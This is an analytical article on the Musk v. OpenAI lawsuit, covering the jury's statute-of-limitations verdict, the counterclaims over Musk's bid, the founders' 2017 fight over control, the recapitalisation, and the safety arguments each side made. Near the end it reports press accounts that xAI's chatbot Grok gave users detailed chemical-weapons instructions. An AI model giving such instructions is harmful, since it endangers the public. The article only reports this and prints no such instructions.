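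Musk made a last attempt at a settlement on 25 April, two days before the trial began, when he messaged Brockman to ask whether OpenAI was interested. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, according to an OpenAI filing described in Gold's *Musk wanted to settle with OpenAI just days before their courtroom showdown*. Musk did not agree. Brockman's suggestion implies that OpenAI still considered its counterclaims active and was willing to drop them to end the case.

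The bid came up at the trial anyway, partly because of a mistake. While OpenAI's lawyers were cross-examining Musk, his team failed to object to a document, which allowed OpenAI to explore wide-ranging evidence about the bid that the court would otherwise have kept out, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*. Gonzalez Rogers paused the trial on 30 April to deal with the problem. Because she then decided to strike Birchall's testimony about the bid, the jury never had a full account of it from either side.

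### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and dismissed his claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" to support the finding.

The statute of limitations is an affirmative defence, a reason to rule for the defendant even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. OpenAI had pleaded 55 such defences in response to Musk's second amended complaint. Musk asked the judge to strike all of them or, failing that, 16 that he considered plainly inadequate. On 29 July 2025 she struck the 16 and left the other 39 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part Motion to Strike*, 2025). She complained that both sides had "repeatedly over-litigated this case" and called their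 tactics "gamesmanship". Toberoff welcomed the order as a rebuke to OpenAI's "strategy of wild distraction", according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. The order did not affect the counterclaims, and it left OpenAI with the statute of limitations defence that later won the trial.

The cut-off date differed by count. The American Bazaar gives the dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two fall exactly three years and two years before Musk filed his federal lawsuit. The last falls three years before he amended it to add Microsoft, so it probably applied to the part of the case against that company. OpenAI argued that the harm Musk alleged had occurred before the relevant dates.

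The jury answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form, The Decoder (2026) reported, and never reached the allegations themselves. Outside the courthouse, OpenAI's lead lawyer, Savitt, said the verdict showed Musk's lawsuit to be "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk, Says His OpenAI Lawsuit Was Too Late* (2026). The verdict did not show this, because filing late is not evidence of Musk's motive. Musk was also wrong to say that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", because the jury had not decided whether they did.

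The jury also did not decide whether Musk had unclean hands, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to help a plaintiff who has behaved wrongfully in the same matter. The doctrine could overlap only partly with OpenAI's counterclaims, because the misconduct must be closely connected to what the plaintiff is suing over. An insincere offer for the charity's assets might qualify, since Musk was asking the court to protect those assets. Insults on X would be much harder to connect. A finding of unclean hands would only have blocked Musk's claims, and OpenAI would still have had to prove its losses to win its counterclaims.

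### Where the counterclaims stand

Savitt also said after the verdict that OpenAI was preparing to bring its counterclaims. *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk* describes them as accusing Musk of abusing the legal process through his lawsuit, but that is not quite what OpenAI pleaded in April 2025. The litigation privilege would be a much stronger defence for the lawsuit than for the publicity around the bid, so it is safer for OpenAI to keep its claims tied to the bid. The defence that defeated Musk will not help him there, because OpenAI countersued only two months after receiving the letter.

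Musk's antitrust claims were also unresolved. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, noted that the trial had produced extensive testimony about intense competition in the AI industry, which would make those claims harder to prove. The same testimony could weaken OpenAI's theory that the bid was unfair because it threatened competition, since disrupting one company is less likely to harm competition in a market with many strong competitors.

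Gonzalez Rogers then tried to get the parties to settle the remaining claims by appointing R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, as mediator, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026), published on 1 July. A mediator helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a result. The appointment covered the antitrust claims, any current or future counterclaims, and every other claim without a final judgment. Nine days later, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. They doubted that the claims were strong, partly because the judge had been sceptical of them.

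The mediation order is the last known sign of the counterclaims. They appear to have been pending on 1 July 2026, but it is unclear whether they were still pending in December, or whether the parties had settled or OpenAI had withdrawn them. If they go ahead, OpenAI can renew its request for discovery about the bid, because the magistrate judge postponed that discovery without ruling it out.

The state of Musk's appeal is also unclear. On the day of the verdict, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In federal court, a party must usually wait to appeal until the judge has resolved every claim in the case, unless she enters a separate final judgment on some of them. Without one, OpenAI's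 unresolved counterclaims could delay Musk's appeal.

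## What did the filings reveal about who was to control OpenAI?

The jury ruled only on dates, so it never decided whose account of OpenAI's early years was right. But the counterclaims, the evidence gathered for the trial and the testimony made many of the founders' private messages public. In 2017 the founders fought over which of them would run a for-profit OpenAI. The later dispute was over whether the nonprofit would keep control of the business.

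### The negotiations of 2017 and 2018

Musk doubted the nonprofit structure before OpenAI had even launched. In November 2015 he told Altman it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. (A C corp is an ordinary American company.)

By mid-2017 the founders could see that donations would not be enough. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2 kept improving with more computing power, and Sutskever told Musk that the hardware for AGI might cost nearly $10 billion. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit until the end of the year, then become a for-profit that also made hardware, and eventually a government project.

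In its counterclaims, OpenAI also quoted Musk as saying that the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now". The quote is second-hand, from a text message in which Brockman summarised a meeting with Musk for Zilis, but Musk's own emails suggest he held a similar view.

In August the bot beat one of the world's best players, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. According to the counterclaims, he wanted to be chief executive of the new for-profit, own most of its equity and control most of its board. He told Brockman and Sutskever that he needed the large stake because a self-sustaining colony on Mars would cost $80 billion. On 15 September Birchall, acting for Musk, registered a Delaware company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, the legal form OpenAI chose seven years later in the restructuring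 that Musk sued to stop.

Musk had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", and at the trial he stressed that this control was to be temporary. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. He would have appointed four members of a 12-seat board, and the other three founders would have had one seat each. His four appointees would have been a majority at the start if only the founders' seven seats were filled, but not on the full board.

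Altman testified that Musk refused to sign a contract promising to give up control later, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When his co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk reportedly said that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman had strong reason to make Musk look bad, but if he was right about the contract, the co-founders would have had only Musk's word that he would give up control.

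Sutskever objected in an email to Musk, copying in Brockman and Altman. He wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". He also asked why Altman was so keen to be chief executive. Musk replied on 20 September that this was "the final straw". He told the others to go off on their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and threatened to stop funding it.

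Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, in late 2017 and again in early 2018, with Tesla as its "cash cow". He put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change at "0%". The other founders declined, and he left the board in February 2018. His complaint later said he had only briefly toyed with the idea, as a way to keep OpenAI in good hands. That is hard to reconcile with his statement at the time that Tesla was "the only path" with any hope of competing with Google.

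### Two readings of the same messages

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury, "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI." The messages support him insofar as both sides wanted a for-profit in 2017 and disagreed mainly over control. They do not show that the later restructuring was right. The founders' private plans could not release a charity from its duties to the public, and Sutskever's objection to control by one man was not an argument for giving control to investors.

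Musk testified that it was fine to have a for-profit that helped the nonprofit, but "it can't become the main thing", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026). This position is coherent, but it fits awkwardly with his own proposals, because a company in which he held most of the equity, or a division of Tesla, would surely have become the main thing.

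Notes of a call in September 2017 also weaken Musk's account. In his court filing, Musk said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduced a longer extract from the notes, in which he wanted to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something" philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", and said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation. The day before OpenAI published the extract, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had adopted Musk's shorter version when she denied OpenAI's request for judgment without a trial.

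Her ruling, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, also contains the evidence that hurt OpenAI most. In September 2017, after Musk's ultimatum, Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. On 6 November Brockman wrote in his private notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", and that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched three months later "then it was a lie". He added that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

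The judge wrote that a jury could read the notes as suggesting that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. At that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, so this was not a finding that Brockman had lied.

OpenAI answered that Brockman was deciding whether to accept an offer that Zilis had brought from Musk in October. Musk wanted the others to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time and agreeing not to poach staff. OpenAI said Brockman and Sutskever never accepted because they thought it would be dishonest to do so and then create a for-profit anyway.

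That explains why Brockman wrote that they "cannot say" they were committed, since he was weighing a promise he had not yet made. It does not explain away the September assurances, or his prediction that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". The fuller notes show that the founders had not settled on a plan. They ranked a B-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and joining Tesla below both.

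The founders were also bargaining over their own shares, so OpenAI's story that they were protecting humanity from one man's control is incomplete. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that Musk's terms would ruin both their "ability to choose" and "the economics". His stake was worth almost $30 billion by the trial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

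Gonzalez Rogers's ruling also addressed whether a donor keeps any power over a charity after leaving its board. Musk had given about $38 million through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. The sponsor of such a fund legally owns the money, and the donor recommends which charities should receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any right to sue over how it used his gifts. The judge disagreed, because that rule would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She left it to the jury to decide whether he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly.

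### What would the nonprofit still have controlled?

By the time OpenAI filed its counterclaims, some investors also had influence over its structure because they could withhold or reclaim money if it did not change. The nonprofit's board could still refuse to restructure, but refusing might have cost the business billions of dollars. OpenAI presented this as a reason to restructure, but it could equally suggest that the charity's directors had already limited their own independence by letting investors set these terms.

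The counterclaims were much less clear about whether the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI wrote that the PBC would have the same mission but would also be accountable to investors and employees. It did not say who would appoint the PBC's directors. The nonprofit was to receive shares, which would give it a vote but not control unless it held a majority or special rights.

The idea of removing the nonprofit from control predates investors' recent demands. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft. One of its aims was to "[r]emove [the] Nonprofit from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", according to a document that Gonzalez Rogers quoted. US tax law forbids charities to operate for private benefit, so the phrase probably refers to the risk that a charity would break that rule by running an increasingly commercial business.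 The plan was to reduce the charity's role, though OpenAI could also have reduced the risk by making the business less commercial.

The nonprofit had already given up most of what it held directly. Musk alleged that the defendants had "drained" it of most of its staff. In the answer it filed with its counterclaims, OpenAI denied this and admitted only that the nonprofit had contributed "certain tangible and intangible assets" to the for-profit in 2019. According to the order on FindLaw, OpenAI's corporate witness later testified that "substantially all" of the intellectual property developed at the nonprofit, and all its employees, had moved to the for-profit. OpenAI may have been denying Musk's loaded wording, but he was largely right that the nonprofit had lost its staff.

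The nonprofit was left with a claim on future profits and the right to run the business, but its control was weaker in practice than on paper. When the nonprofit's board removed Altman in November 2023, employees protested and he was back within five days.

### How the nonprofit kept control

On 11 April 2025, two days after OpenAI filed its counterclaims, twelve former employees asked the court to accept a brief supporting Musk. They argued that the nonprofit's control was central to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them. Their support was useful to Musk because, unlike him, they were not running a competitor. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief on 1 May because it made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions. She did not rule on whether the claims were true.

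On 5 May, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control, although the capped-profit company would still become a PBC. Toberoff called this a dodge because charitable assets would still enrich private people. He had a point about the money, but the change addressed much of the objection to the original plan.

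OpenAI completed the restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the PBC, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also kept the power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, so its control does not depend on a majority of the shares. The foundation's independence is less certain, because the two boards started with nearly the same members and Altman sat on both.

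At its stated value of $130 billion, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about a third more than Musk's bid of $97.375 billion, and the nonprofit kept the control it would have lost in a sale. But OpenAI as a whole had become more valuable since the bid. The stake's stated value implies a total of about $500 billion (130 ÷ 0.26). Musk's price was about 19% of that, compared with about 29% of the highest valuation under discussion in February 2025. Comparing the stake with the bid therefore does not show whether Musk had offered too little, or whether his bid helped the nonprofit get more.

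The nonprofit also traded one kind of claim on profits for another. Under the old structure it would have received everything above the investors' caps. An OpenAI witness put the total cap at "north of $250 billion", so the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for its share. Shares entitle it to part of the gains from the start. If P is the total profit ever paid out, in billions of dollars, and the cap is exactly $250 billion, the two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same when

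P − 250 = 0.26P, or P ≈ 338.

The old claim pays more than the shares only above about $338 billion. This calculation is rough because it ignores timing and future share sales, and some of the caps were due to rise. But it shows that the nonprofit gave up a larger payout if AGI proved enormously profitable, which was the outcome the caps were designed for.

By the end of the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy estimated the Foundation's assets at roughly $200 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk had asked the court to undo the recapitalisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, but the verdict ended that attempt.

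### Fear of another bid, and of Musk's allies

OpenAI still feared a takeover in September 2025, when the court ordered it to give Musk its restructuring plans. He could have used them to make a better-informed offer that would have been harder to dismiss as a sham.

OpenAI also looked for Musk's influence among its other critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits among them, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI had some grounds for asking about links to Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting his request for an injunction, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 moratorium letter, had received money from him years earlier.

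OpenAI's demands for information went well beyond Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. The subpoena also asked for his communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had simply asked, he would happily have told it that Musk did not fund his group.

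Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the dispute on Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. His reply justifies questions about Musk's money, since OpenAI alleged that Musk was running a campaign against it, but does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about state legislation from Encode, a small nonprofit. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not "seem great".

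### Safety as an argument about control

Each side also argued that the other was too careless to be trusted with AGI. Musk's November 2024 complaint cited several departures from OpenAI. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, which worked on the risks of highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another former researcher, Carroll Wainwright, worried that the nonprofit's board would not be able to control the for-profit. Miles Brundage left in October, when OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. Musk also objected that OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its usage policies.

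OpenAI denied that its safety practices had deteriorated but admitted that these people had left and that it had broken up the AGI Readiness team. It said it had moved the team's staff to other groups to make its safety work more effective. It did not dispute Leike's words and referred the court to his post. The criticism from Leike and Wainwright deserves more weight than Musk's, since they had seen the work from inside and did not own a competitor. Musk's complaint was weaker where it presented other executives' departures as protests without quoting any safety concerns from them.

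OpenAI replied by attacking xAI. It cited a study that scored xAI 0 out of 5 for risk management because the company had "barely published anything" on the subject. The score is good evidence of poor disclosure, but weaker evidence of what xAI did internally. OpenAI also cited press reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had given users detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. These are reasons to distrust Musk as OpenAI's owner, but they do not address what Leike said about OpenAI.

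At the trial, Musk testified that AI had to be kept away from people seeking to profit from it, to stop it "killing us all", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Bloomberg reported that he also conceded that a for-profit structure created "some safety risk" and that xAI had that risk too. The same risk would have applied to the for-profit he had wanted to run in 2017.
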